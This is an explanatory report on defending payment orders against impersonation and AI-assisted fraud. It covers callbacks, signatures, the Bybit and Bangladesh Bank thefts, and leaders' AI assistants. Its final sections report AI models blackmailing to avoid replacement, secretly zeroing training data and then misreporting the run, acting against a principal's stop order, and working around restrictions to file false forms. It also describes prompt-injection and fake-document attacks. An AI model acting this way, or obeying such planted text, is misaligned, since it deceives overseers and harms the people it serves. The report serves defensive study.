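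The codes show that a launch order came from the president, who needs nobody else's agreement to give it. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. He could not have learned this from the codes, and crews could not learn from them that a president had given an order because an AI system supplied a false warning of attack. The president would still pass the challenge, and the crews would receive a valid message.

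### Whether people make the call

In AFP's survey, which drew 465 responses from finance professionals in January 2026, 94% of organizations said they verified transfer requests by calling an authorized contact on a number from official records. Of those, 63% called the practice very effective. These figures describe policies, as reported by the departments that run them, and don't measure how often an employee with an urgent order actually makes the call. One respondent said that in one case, new bank details went into the system before the treasury department could confirm them.

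Few studies directly measure how often people follow callback rules, so the best evidence comes from experiments on obedience. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes one in which Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man telephone 22 nurses on night duty, say he was "Dr Smith" from the psychiatry department, and order 20 mg of a drug called Astroten for a patient. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form in about ten minutes. None of the nurses had met him. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules forbade giving medication on a telephoned order.

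The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before the patient received any. By then 21 of the 22 had set out to give it. Only one had questioned who the caller was and why he was on the ward. About half of those who complied had not noticed the dose was too high, and the rest assumed a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The nurses said afterwards that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became very annoyed when a nurse refused.

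In 1977 Rank and Jacobson got a very different result when they telephoned 18 nurses and ordered them to give an overdose. Only two prepared to give it. According to the psychology student magazine Spiegeloog, the other 16 all tried to check whether the order was correct. This time the caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was the familiar Valium, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. JoVE, which publishes science teaching material, attributes the difference to the chance to discuss the order. That may be right, but the researchers changed all three conditions at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

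Both experiments are small and old, and they tested nurses rather than accountants, but they suggest when employees are likely to check. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew enough about Valium to see that the order was wrong, whoever was calling. A finance director may likewise notice an absurd sum, but he would have no such clue if both the order and the seller were believable. The "Lawyer Call" script in the New York case was also meant to cut the employee off from colleagues, which would put her closer to the position of Hofling's nurses.

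People may follow a wrong instruction even when colleagues are nearby. In a 2020 simulation of emergencies involving children, also described by Simply Psychology, a senior doctor working with the researchers gave 48 hospital teams an incorrect drug order, and half of them followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order when their members challenged one another poorly and when the doctor behaved more hierarchically.

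People also overestimate their own willingness to refuse. Hofling's team described the telephone call to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 said they would not give the drug. This group was mostly students and came from a different hospital, so the contrast with the 21 nurses who complied is only rough. Still, a company should not rely on a survey that asks staff whether they would ring the chief executive. It can instead check large payments against the record of callbacks and count the payments that have none.

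More recent studies of fraud measure whether people comply with a request, which is not quite the same as whether they check it. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) reports that fraudulent telephone calls succeeded 6.6% of the time and fraudulent emails 48.3%. Distrust was the most common reason for refusing the calls. This is encouraging, but distrust could also hinder a genuine callback. A chief executive may not want to discuss a $2 million payment with someone calling from an unknown number, so the two should agree in advance which number the caller will use.

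In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants judged emails that an AI model had written to deceive them. They often became suspicious because a real request would have come another way, such as by telephone or through an internal website. The researchers note that a model may have personal details about its target without having information about which channel the target's workplace uses. They recommend training staff to use contact methods they already know. An AI system inside the company could learn the usual channel from old messages, so checking for an unusual channel works mainly against outsiders.

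Missed callbacks reduce e, the share of false orders that a check catches. A callback that exposes 95% of false orders when staff make it exposes only about 48% if they make it half the time. The manufacturer might gain more from getting staff to call more often than from buying a better telephone system. It can set the payment form to require the number called and the time of the call before anyone can continue. The chief executive can also tell her staff, before any order arrives, that she expects them to call her about large payments, and she can be pleasant when they do.

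### The proposals in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) argues that companies spend too much on detecting fakes and too little on protecting the moment of decision. Its central idea is "decision compression", in which attackers reduce the time and channels a victim has for checking. They set a deadline, invoke a senior person's rank, demand secrecy and keep the victim busy on the channels that could otherwise be used to reach the real leader.

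The proposed defence has three parts: Calm, Check and Confirm. The employee waits at least five minutes before starting to authorize any high-value request, however urgent it seems. The employee then verifies the request through a contact method stored beforehand. Above a set amount, two authorized people must approve the request, and each must check it separately. The separate checks improve on ordinary dual control.

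There is little evidence for the package as a whole. Ashraf divides an attack into eight stages and lists 17 facts to record about each incident, but applies the list to only one case, the Arup fraud. The record of that case is inconsistent. Ashraf classes the time the victim had to decide as "compressed", which the paper defines as 5 to 30 minutes, but also says the victim decided on the same day, which is a separate category. The deception lasted about a week, so a five-minute pause would probably have made no difference.

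Ashraf acknowledges that no controlled experiment has tested the model, but offers testable predictions, including that organizations with a compulsory pause will suffer fewer successful attacks than similar organizations without one. The paper also cites an experiment by other researchers in which an AI agent got 46% of people to comply over week-long conversations, compared with 18% for human operators. This result supports the concern about AI persuasion but gives less support to the pause, because someone who has trusted an impostor for a week, or for two months as in Mobile, is unlikely to stop trusting them in five minutes.

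Ashraf also predicts that as more companies adopt callbacks, attackers will answer the confirming calls with cloned voices, and that the share of such cases will rise after 2024. An outside attacker would first have to take over the leader's number, for example by moving it to another SIM card. An AI system that administers the company's telephones could redirect the calls with one forwarding rule, so the number on the finance director's printed card should belong to a phone that the company's systems do not control.

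## Signing instructions so that changes show

A callback works only if the finance director reaches the real chief executive and she remembers the details. A digital signature is attached to the order, so he can check it while she is on a plane, even if an AI system runs every channel the order came through. Signatures are therefore a strong defence against alteration. Their weakness is that the person holding the signing device may not understand the data it signs.

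### How a signature works

The chief executive's device first runs the order through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The device then combines the hash with her secret key to produce the signature. When the order arrives, the finance director's software computes a hash of the text it received and uses the chief executive's public key to check whether the signature matches that hash.

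A toy version of RSA, one of the most common signature schemes, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the order is to pay account 40817263. As a simple hash, divide the account number by 31 and keep the remainder, which is 28. The chief executive's secret key is 7. Her device raises 28 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

28⁷ mod 33 = 19.

The signature is 19. Her public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33, so the finance director's software computes

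19³ mod 33 = 6,859 mod 33 = 28.

The signature gives 28, which matches the hash of the order, so the check succeeds. If an AI system changes the last digit of the account number so that the order reads 40817268, the hash (the remainder after dividing by 31) becomes 2. The signature still gives 28, so the check fails.

Numbers this small offer no real protection. About one account number in 31 has the same remainder as the original, so an attacker could find another account that passes. A real hash function such as SHA-256 covers the whole order and has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two orders with the same result. An attacker could also work out the secret key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Subtracting 1 from each factor and multiplying gives 20, and the secret key is 7 because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. A modern RSA key might use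 a 925-digit number in place of 33, which no known method can factor on an ordinary computer in any useful time.

A successful check shows that whoever signed the order had the secret key and that the order has not changed since.

### Stopping old orders from being reused

A signature stays valid when someone copies the signed file. If the chief executive signs an order in March to pay a supplier $80,000, an AI system with access to the mail archive could send the same file again in June, and the signature would pass verification.

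The order therefore needs a serial number, a date, an expiry time and the recipient's name, all inside the signed text. The finance director's software keeps a list of the serial numbers it has accepted and refuses any order that reuses one. It can drop a number from the list once that order has expired. A date in the accompanying email would not help, because the signature does not cover it.

Serial numbers can also reveal missing messages. An AI system that runs the mail can delete a signed cancellation, even though it cannot forge one. If order 41 arrives straight after order 39, the finance director should ask what happened to order 40. He will not see a gap if the deleted message was the latest one, so he still has reason to call before making a very large payment.

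### What common tools prove

Many companies already use digital signatures without realizing it. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a company's mail server signs outgoing messages with a key that belongs to its domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. A related standard, DMARC, lets the company ask other mail systems to reject messages that show its domain as the sender but fail checks such as DKIM. Together they make it hard for an outsider to forge the company's exact address. They don't stop mail from a look-alike domain, because the owner of that domain can sign it correctly. They also don't stop messages from a hijacked mailbox, because the server signs whatever the mailbox sends.

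S/MIME gives a mailbox its own signing key, and a certificate from a trusted organization links the key to the address. The signature covers the text and attachments. But if the chief executive's mail program signs automatically, an AI system that can send from her account can probably sign as her too.

A passkey is a secret key that she keeps on a phone, computer or hardware token and uses to log in. The website sends a random number, and the device signs it after she enters a PIN or touches a fingerprint reader. The passkey works only with the website where she registered it, so an impostor cannot relay her answer from a fake site. But the signature covers only the random number, not a payment. Once she has logged in, other software on her computer may be able to enter its own payment order.

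Content credentials, a standard from a group called C2PA, attach a signed history to an image, recording or document. The history might record which camera made a video and which program edited it. Anyone can strip the history out, and most files never had one, so its absence means little. A camera could also film a screen playing a deepfake and attach an accurate record of when it did so.

| Tool | What a valid result shows | How a false order could still pass |
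|---|---|---|
| DKIM and DMARC | The message came through a system approved for that mail domain | Look-alike domain, hijacked mailbox, AI with permission to send |
| S/MIME | Someone or something used that mailbox's key | Software that signs automatically |
| Passkey or hardware token | Someone unlocked the device, or an account holding a copy of the key | Software that acts after the login |
| Content credentials | The file matches the history that the signer recorded | Misleading content with an accurate history |

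None of these tools shows that the chief executive read the order.

### Approval codes tied to one payment

EU technical standards that took effect in 2019 generally require payment firms to use "dynamic linking" when a customer approves an online payment. The customer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code must work only for that amount and payee. If malicious software changes either one afterwards, the code becomes invalid.

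A bank can make changes to a payment detectable by having its phone app calculate a code from the amount, the payee's account number and a secret key. If a clerk approves a payment to a seller and someone then swaps the account number, the bank's calculation gives a different code and the bank refuses the payment.

The rule has gaps that matter to a company. For a batch of payments, the code has to cover only the total and the list of payees, so an attacker may be able to move money from one listed payee to another. Banks may also apply different security to payment systems reserved for businesses, if regulators consider it at least as safe. If an AI system changed the invoice before the clerk opened it, the clerk would get a valid code for the wrong account. The EU has been working on a replacement for the underlying law since 2023, so companies should check the current text.

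The standards also require payment firms to protect the information a customer sees when approving a payment. The largest cryptocurrency theft on record happened because the people approving a transfer saw false information.

### How Bybit's staff signed away a wallet

On 21 February 2025, employees of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer out of a "cold wallet", a store of funds kept offline. Their approval gave thieves control of the whole wallet. The FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025), and other estimates start at about $1.4 billion.

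At least three people had to sign any transaction from this wallet. They signed through Safe{Wallet}, another company's website, which showed each signer the proposed transaction and collected the signatures. The thieves attacked that website. According to a statement from Safe quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the thieves broke into a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February, when the developer downloaded a malicious project that looked like a stock investment simulator.

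The developer's account required a second login step, but the thieves bypassed it by stealing session tokens, temporary files that show a user has already logged in. *Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction by the security software company Elastic, reports that they entered Safe's cloud systems the next day. They worked during the developer's usual hours and went undetected, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. An archived copy of Safe's website shows that it contained their code by 19 February.

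Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain what the code did when someone opened a transaction:

1. It checked whether the wallet belonged to Bybit. For other customers, the website worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the transfer that the employee meant to sign and substituted a different transaction.
3. It sent the substitute to the employee's hardware wallet, a small device that holds the secret key, for signing.
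4. It put the original details back beside the new signature before passing them on, so the next signer would see the expected transfer.

Rivas and colleagues infer from the code that every signer saw the intended transfer on the website. This fits the account of Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last. The blockchain security company CertiK reports that he described seeing a correct address and details on Safe's genuine website.

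The substitute transaction made the wallet run the thieves' code, which replaced the program that controlled the wallet. The thieves could then take everything in it. A limit on the size of transfers would not have stopped the transaction, because its amount was zero. The transaction resembled an order to change a company's approval rules, which needs stricter control than any single payment.

The signers could also have checked the transaction on their hardware wallets, which have small screens that the thieves did not control. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* reports that Zhou admitted he had not fully verified the transaction on his device. But careful reading might not have been enough, because the differences were in long strings of characters and a code that had changed from 0 to 1, and Bybit had intentionally signed a similar-looking transaction in January.

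All the signatures were valid, and requiring several signatures added little protection because the signers relied on the same website. Bybit also had an AI system that screened withdrawals for fraud, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* suggests that checking Safe's website was probably outside that system's scope.

DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that the thieves removed their code two minutes after the theft, and that investigators had found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. The thieves took 17 days to get from the laptop of someone outside Bybit to the signers' screens. An AI system that maintains a company's payment software would have access to those screens from the start.

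### False records at Bangladesh Bank

The theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 involved false records as well as false orders. Dark Reading's *Malware At Root Of Bangladesh Bank Heist Lies To SWIFT Financial Platform* reports that attackers obtained the credentials the bank used to approve payments. They then sent payment orders over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange such messages. Silicon UK's *Bangladesh Bank Attackers ‘Hacked SWIFT Software’* reports nearly three dozen attempted transfers from the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They totalled $951 million, and $81 million was still missing when BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* came out.

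BAE Systems, a defence and security company, had found malicious software in online collections and believed the attackers had used it to hide the transfers. According to SecurityWeek, the software changed two bytes in the memory of the bank's SWIFT program so that every validity check counted as passed. In a Reuters report carried by Fortune (2016), a BAE researcher said the software could delete records of outgoing transfers, intercept messages confirming them and change the balances in the logs.

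The bank also printed its confirmations, but the software altered the data before it reached the printer. A printed list, like the one suggested earlier for payments on hold, is therefore only as reliable as the system that sends data to the printer. The manufacturer should get its list directly from its bank, by a route that its own payment system does not control.

BAE inferred the link between this software and the theft, but police in Bangladesh said at the time that they had not found the software on the bank's machines. They had found other weaknesses, including the lack of a firewall. SWIFT said its own network was unaffected. In New York, the orders would have looked like genuine messages from the bank because they came through the bank's real connection with its real credentials.

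### Showing signers what they are signing

In both thefts, people relied on a display that the attackers controlled. The best remedy is a trusted display. The device that holds the secret key shows the order on its own screen, using the same data it is about to sign. An AI system that controls the chief executive's laptop could still send a false order to the device, but the wrong account number would appear on the screen. To keep the display trustworthy, the device should run almost no other software, and the company's ordinary support staff and systems should not be able to update it.

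The display also has to be readable. Rivas and colleagues note that some hardware wallets can show a transaction's fields by name, but that these devices could not clearly show what a complicated instruction nested inside another would do. They argue that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet program that could make only the kinds of transfer Bybit needed. A company can apply the same idea by signing a short form with the payee, account, amount, purpose, serial number and expiry time. A long document is harder to check on a small screen and may contain text that its signer never sees.

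The screen helps only if someone reads it, so the chief executive can read the amount and account number aloud from the device while the finance director compares them with his own copy of the contract. They should compare the entire account number. People often look only at the first and last few characters, and criminals can exploit this with cryptocurrency addresses, which anyone can generate for free. An Ethereum address has 40 characters with 16 possible values each, so matching the first four and last four takes about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, attempts, which a computer can make fairly quickly. A criminal would find it much harder to open a bank account with a chosen number, but checking every digit takes only a few seconds.

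When people cannot read a transaction, a second computer can decode exactly what the device is about to sign and describe its effect in plain words. The Wilson Center recommends such simulations and delays on large withdrawals. A simulation would have shown that Bybit's "transfer" replaced the wallet's controlling program. The second computer can also enforce a policy, such as allowing only payments to listed accounts.

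This decoder needs different software and a different administrator from the payment system. If the same AI system maintains both, it could make them show the same false details. Blockworks reports that security companies rushed to claim after the theft that their technology would have prevented it, and quotes the researcher Taylor Monahan's warning that elaborate products give attackers more to attack. A small program that checks a short form is easier to inspect than a large platform, and a short form is probably enough for ordinary bank payments.

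### Issuing, replacing and resetting keys

The finance director's check works only if he has the right public key. If an AI system replaced his copy of the chief executive's key with one of its own, he would accept its forgeries and reject her real orders.

A company should enrol each leader in person. The leader's signing device creates the secret key and never releases it. Two people, perhaps the finance director and the company's chief lawyer, watch this and write down the public key's fingerprint, a short hash that identifies the key. They keep their copies on paper, and both must take part in any change to the company's list of keys. If an AI agent acts for the chief executive, it should have a separate key so that nobody confuses its orders with hers.

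When she replaces her device, she can sign the new key with the old one. A thief who had the old key could do the same, so the two witnesses should also check the new key's fingerprint with her.

If someone steals the device, the company has to revoke the key, which means telling every recipient to stop accepting it. The thief might backdate a forged order to get around this, so recipients should log when each order arrives and reject any signed with that key that first appears after the revocation, whatever its date.

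Resetting a leader's access is often the easiest way for an impostor to get it. The chief executive will eventually lose her device or forget her PIN, and somebody will have to restore her access. Anyone who can do this alone can also give an impostor access in her name. An AI system that handles technical support, as in the example of three false confirmations, could issue itself her credentials without having to steal them. An expensive hardware token adds little security if the help desk will replace it after a phone call from someone who sounds like her.

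Adding a credential should require stronger proof than using an existing one. Elastic reports that the Bybit thieves tried to register their own device for the second login step on the developer's account, but the stolen session did not allow it. The theft still succeeded because they could keep using that session, so sessions also need to be short.

A company could require two people from different departments to approve any reset of a leader's signing key, including one who has seen the leader in person. It could also delay the reset by a day and notify both the leader, on her personal phone, and the chair of the board. Keeping a spare token in a safe makes resets rarer. If the chief executive loses her token while abroad, her named deputy can sign until she returns. This may be inconvenient, but it is safer than an urgent reset requested by someone on the phone.

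### Whether the algorithms are still safe

Anyone who can factor the large number in an RSA public key can forge its owner's signatures. Other signature schemes depend on other hard problems, and AI systems have recently become good at finding new mathematical methods.

On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of classified and military systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

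The agencies did not name the affected algorithms, and experts disagree about what the warning implies. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Many current signatures, including those of many passkeys, rely on these curves. His evidence is that the NSA told operators to look for systems that use the curves but did not list RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits.

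Browser makers' decisions give Valsorda's reading some support. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that Chrome and Mozilla have announced moves away from P-256, the best-known of these curves. Chrome will still accept it in certificates for individual websites, which suggests that an attack is either unproven or expensive. This gives the manufacturer a reason to plan a replacement, but not to stop trusting signed orders this week.

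The main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier in the week of the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a new attack on some lattice problems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company said the attack did not break the standards in practice but made it somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run. *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) jokes that using the attack would take a quantum computer bigger than the universe.

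On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to move to these standards faster, starting with their most critical systems, and called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections given what AI can now do.

Valsorda recommends using ML-DSA for signatures where possible. Where it is not yet available, he suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the larger curve P-384 as a stopgap. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) gives NIST's long-term timetable. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030, so anyone still using them will be accepting some risk (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). It will disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Britain's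 National Cyber Security Centre still recommends a measured approach for most users.

A method of forging signatures discovered in 2032 would not threaten a payment order that expired in 2026. The archive is more exposed, because a future forger could create an order dated 2026 with an apparently valid signature. The company can guard against this by regularly giving hashes of its signed orders to an outside party, such as its auditor. A forged order would not match any hash from that date.

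Hardware may be the slowest part to change. Garrett notes that most security chips in computers more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. Keeping a weaker key in such a chip may still be safer than keeping a stronger one in an ordinary file. He estimates that extracting a key from a chip costs at most tens of thousands of dollars, so the chip remains the better choice if breaking P-256 costs more than that, but nobody has said publicly whether it does. Hurst advises buyers to ask before signing a contract how the product's algorithm can be changed, since they may have to replace the circuit board.

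The new signatures are larger. Slides by Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, list 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA, compared with 384 for 3,072-bit RSA. The extra size doesn't matter for an email, but it may for a small token. A company can sign each order with both an old scheme and a new one, so that a forger has to break both. This works only if the finance director's software rejects orders that carry just one of the signatures. Similarly, replacing a weak key protects a company only once recipients stop accepting the old one.

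The thieves who robbed Bybit and Bangladesh Bank didn't break any cryptographic algorithm. For a company choosing what to fix first, a screen that shows signers false details or a credential that is easy to reset is probably more urgent than a new attack on elliptic curves.

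## When a leader's own AI assistant sends or edits instructions

A chief executive's AI assistant may work inside her real mailbox, so its messages come from the right address and pass the mail server's checks. If her computer signs mail automatically, they also carry her digital signature. A finance director who receives an order this way can't tell from the message whether she wrote it, approved it or never saw it. He needs to know what she has authorized the assistant to do and whether that includes this order.

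### Drafting, sending and exceeding permission

Many assistants only draft orders for the chief executive to read and send. An order she sends is hers, although she may miss an error or approve it without reading it.

Under a standing delegation, a leader tells her AI assistant in advance what it may send without asking her, such as orders of up to $10,000 to existing suppliers. She may never see a particular order, but it has her authority, as it would if a human deputy had placed it.

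An assistant exceeds its delegation when it sends something that the leader neither approved nor allowed in advance. If an assistant with a $10,000 limit sends an order for $2 million as the leader's own, that is impersonation, even though the order comes from the leader's account.

Mail systems have long offered a partial solution, designed for human secretaries. Microsoft's Exchange software lets an administrator give a secretary permission to "send as" the boss, so recipients see only the boss's name, or to "send on behalf of" the boss, so they see both names. If a company gives an AI assistant the "send as" permission, recipients lose the easiest way to tell who sent a message.

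### What leaders' assistants and doubles do

The publicly known AI doubles of executives mostly speak for them rather than give orders. In May 2025 the chief executives of Zoom and the payments company Klarna used AI avatars of themselves to present parts of their quarterly results. The chatbot at the Society for Human Resource Management, described earlier, only gives feedback on ideas.

These audiences know they are dealing with a double. But staff who are used to seeing one may not be suspicious of a slightly odd face on a video call, and a good double would be useful to an impostor who stole it. It helps to have a rule that the double never gives instructions, so any order from it is invalid.

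Other assistants act on people's behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a December 2025 market in which AI agents traded belongings on behalf of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each person about what they might sell or buy, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. The employees had given their agents authority in advance, with a firm spending limit, so a bad bargain could cost little.

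There is little public evidence on how many leaders let an AI assistant send instructions to staff without review. Employees therefore cannot assume that a person read a leader's message before it went out.

### Changes nobody intended

An assistant can alter an instruction even when no attacker is involved. Suppose the chief executive dictates, "Pay the $2 million deposit on Thursday unless the survey finds contamination," and the assistant shortens this to "Pay the $2 million deposit on Thursday." Translation can also change the meaning, because 1.500 means one thousand five hundred in German but one and a half in English.

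In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured how such errors build up. They gave 19 AI models real documents from 52 fields and asked for an edit followed by its reverse. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference was an error. Each model made ten of these round trips in a row, for a total of 20 edits.

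After two edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted 3% to 6% of the content, by the researchers' scoring. After 20 edits, the average was about 25%. The best models mostly changed content instead of deleting it, which makes the damage harder to notice.

Most of the loss came from a few large errors. More than 80% of the damage by these three models came from round trips in which a document's score fell by at least 10 points. By the twentieth edit, 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's included at least one such drop. This makes spot checks unreliable. If one of ten edited documents contains a serious error, a manager who reads two of them at random has an 80% chance of missing it.

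The figures probably overstate the risk to a payment order, although one wrong digit is enough to misdirect a payment. The test documents were thousands of words long and came with unneeded files on related topics, and the tasks involved heavy restructuring. With much shorter documents, GPT-5.4 kept about 91% of the content after 20 edits, compared with 72% in the main experiment. Newer models may also do better. OpenAI's score rose from 15% to 72% between two models released 16 months apart, and developers have since released stronger ones.

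A digital signature catches these changes only if the assistant makes them after the chief executive signs. If the assistant drops the condition about the survey before she signs, her signature covers the shortened order. If the finance director also has an assistant that summarizes his mail, he may act on a faulty summary even though the signed original is intact.

A company can keep assistants from writing or editing the most important details of a payment instruction. Its software can copy the payee, amount and account number from the contract into a form with a separate box for conditions. The assistant writes only the covering message. The chief executive checks the form against her own notes before signing, and the finance director reads the signed form itself. An assistant can still summarize a long report for either of them, but neither should approve a payment based on the summary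 alone.

### Instructions hidden in incoming messages

In prompt injection, text that an AI system reads redirects what it does. Suppose a fraudster writes in an email, perhaps in print too small for a person to notice, that any AI assistant should use a different account number in the next payment order. The assistant receives the chief executive's request and the fraudster's email together as text. Developers train models to treat such an email as information, not a command, but this does not always work.

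An outside attacker who sends one email may be able to use the access of an AI assistant inside the organization, without needing a password. The resulting order comes from the usual account and may carry a valid signature, because the assistant did send it.

The danger is greatest when an assistant can read private files, receives text from strangers and can send messages or payments. Removing any one of these abilities limits the harm. A company could use one assistant to read outside mail and another to prepare payments, and pass only fixed fields, such as an invoice number, between them. The payment software should compare the account number with the one on file, because a fraudster can also put a false number in a fixed field.

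False documents can also mislead an agent about who is in charge. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* describes how journalists tested Claudius, an AI agent running a small shop. They showed it fake board meeting notes that suspended its AI supervisor's authority, and it cut all its prices to zero. By the end of the trial, the shop had lost more than $1,000. A human manager could have called a board member to check, and an agent needs a similar safeguard, such as software that accepts a change in authority only with the right signature.

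Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends that users run a web-browsing assistant in a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts, such as bank accounts, and review its proposed actions before approving them. A password manager can fill in logins without revealing the password to the assistant, but an assistant that is logged in can still do damage. A company that wants an assistant to handle payments cannot keep it away from the bank entirely, so the company needs limits in the payment software.

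### Agents in simulated companies

Simulations provide the most detailed evidence that agents may send messages nobody authorized. In 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model attempted blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96% of tested scenarios, especially when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. In one run, it read emails suggesting that the company would shut it down, then threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

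Anthropic now says it has removed this behaviour from its newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But better test results can be misleading if a model recognizes the test. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company did not report full results for one set of extreme scenarios. The model often remarked that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations.

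*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations closer to the case of a leader's assistant. In one simulation, an agent works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company. He tells it to notify investors that they will share $180,000, a figure that conceals a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5, in one run, sent the notice to all 11 investors and later removed the payment from a company file at his request.

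In another run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices and then found stronger evidence of fraud. It passed facts from Marcus's files to the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop acting, but while he was away, it warned investors not to rely on the notice.

Marcus had not authorized the warning, though it was more accurate than the message he had ordered. A company may well want its assistants to refuse to help with fraud, but if they can also write to outsiders on their own initiative, recipients can't tell which messages come from the leader. The company could instead let an assistant report concerns under its own name to a designated person, such as the company's chief lawyer.

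An agent can also undermine an instruction after it arrives. In another simulation, a project leader ordered an AI training run that Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to. The model secretly replaced the approved data with zeros and reported that the run had completed successfully. It disclosed the change only when the leader asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary left out any changes. A manager who checks an agent's work should ask equally specific questions, and preferably check the files too.

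Gemini made secret changes in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario. One other model did so in 1 of 20 runs, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs combined. Lynch and colleagues had searched for situations that produced failures, partly by adjusting them to particular models, so these rates do not predict how often agents would make secret changes in an ordinary office.

### Tests that reached real organizations

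Some tests of AI models have affected people outside the tests. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model submitted a form falsely indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days after the model sent it.

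*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) describes a similar case. An Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The White House has since told AI companies they must report and fix such incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw or bypassed a restriction on data that required a fee or access token. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

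Persistence would be a serious fault in an assistant that handles payments. If a $10,000 limit blocked an invoice for $12,000, the assistant might submit two orders for $6,000. Anthropic's report gives no basis for estimating how often this would happen. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the report does not state how many incidents or transcripts there were, or in what share of runs Claude misbehaved. Anthropic says new software blocked every case it described, but it has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that the software works reliably.

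In earlier tests, Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without human permission, according to NDTV's account of a February 2026 risk report.

### Agents in real use

In a video released in May 2026, the British mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry gave an AI agent real accounts and errands. *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026), a blog post, recommends the video. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* reports that she built the agent, called Cass, with two software specialists and gave it a real credit card. They used OpenClaw, a free tool for running AI agents.

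One errand was to complain about a pothole in the London borough of Greenwich. Cass found the right address, wrote to the council, and also contacted Fry's Member of Parliament. According to Claw Times, Cass signed the letter with Fry's real name, which she had not authorized, next to its own email address. The council could have noticed that the address was not hers. If Cass had been working from Fry's own mailbox, the council would not have had that clue.

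Claw Times also reports that Cass tried to buy 50 paperclips but could not get past a website's defences against automated software. The repeated attempts cost more than $100 in AI model fees. A company therefore needs to limit what an agent can spend on running itself as well as on purchases.

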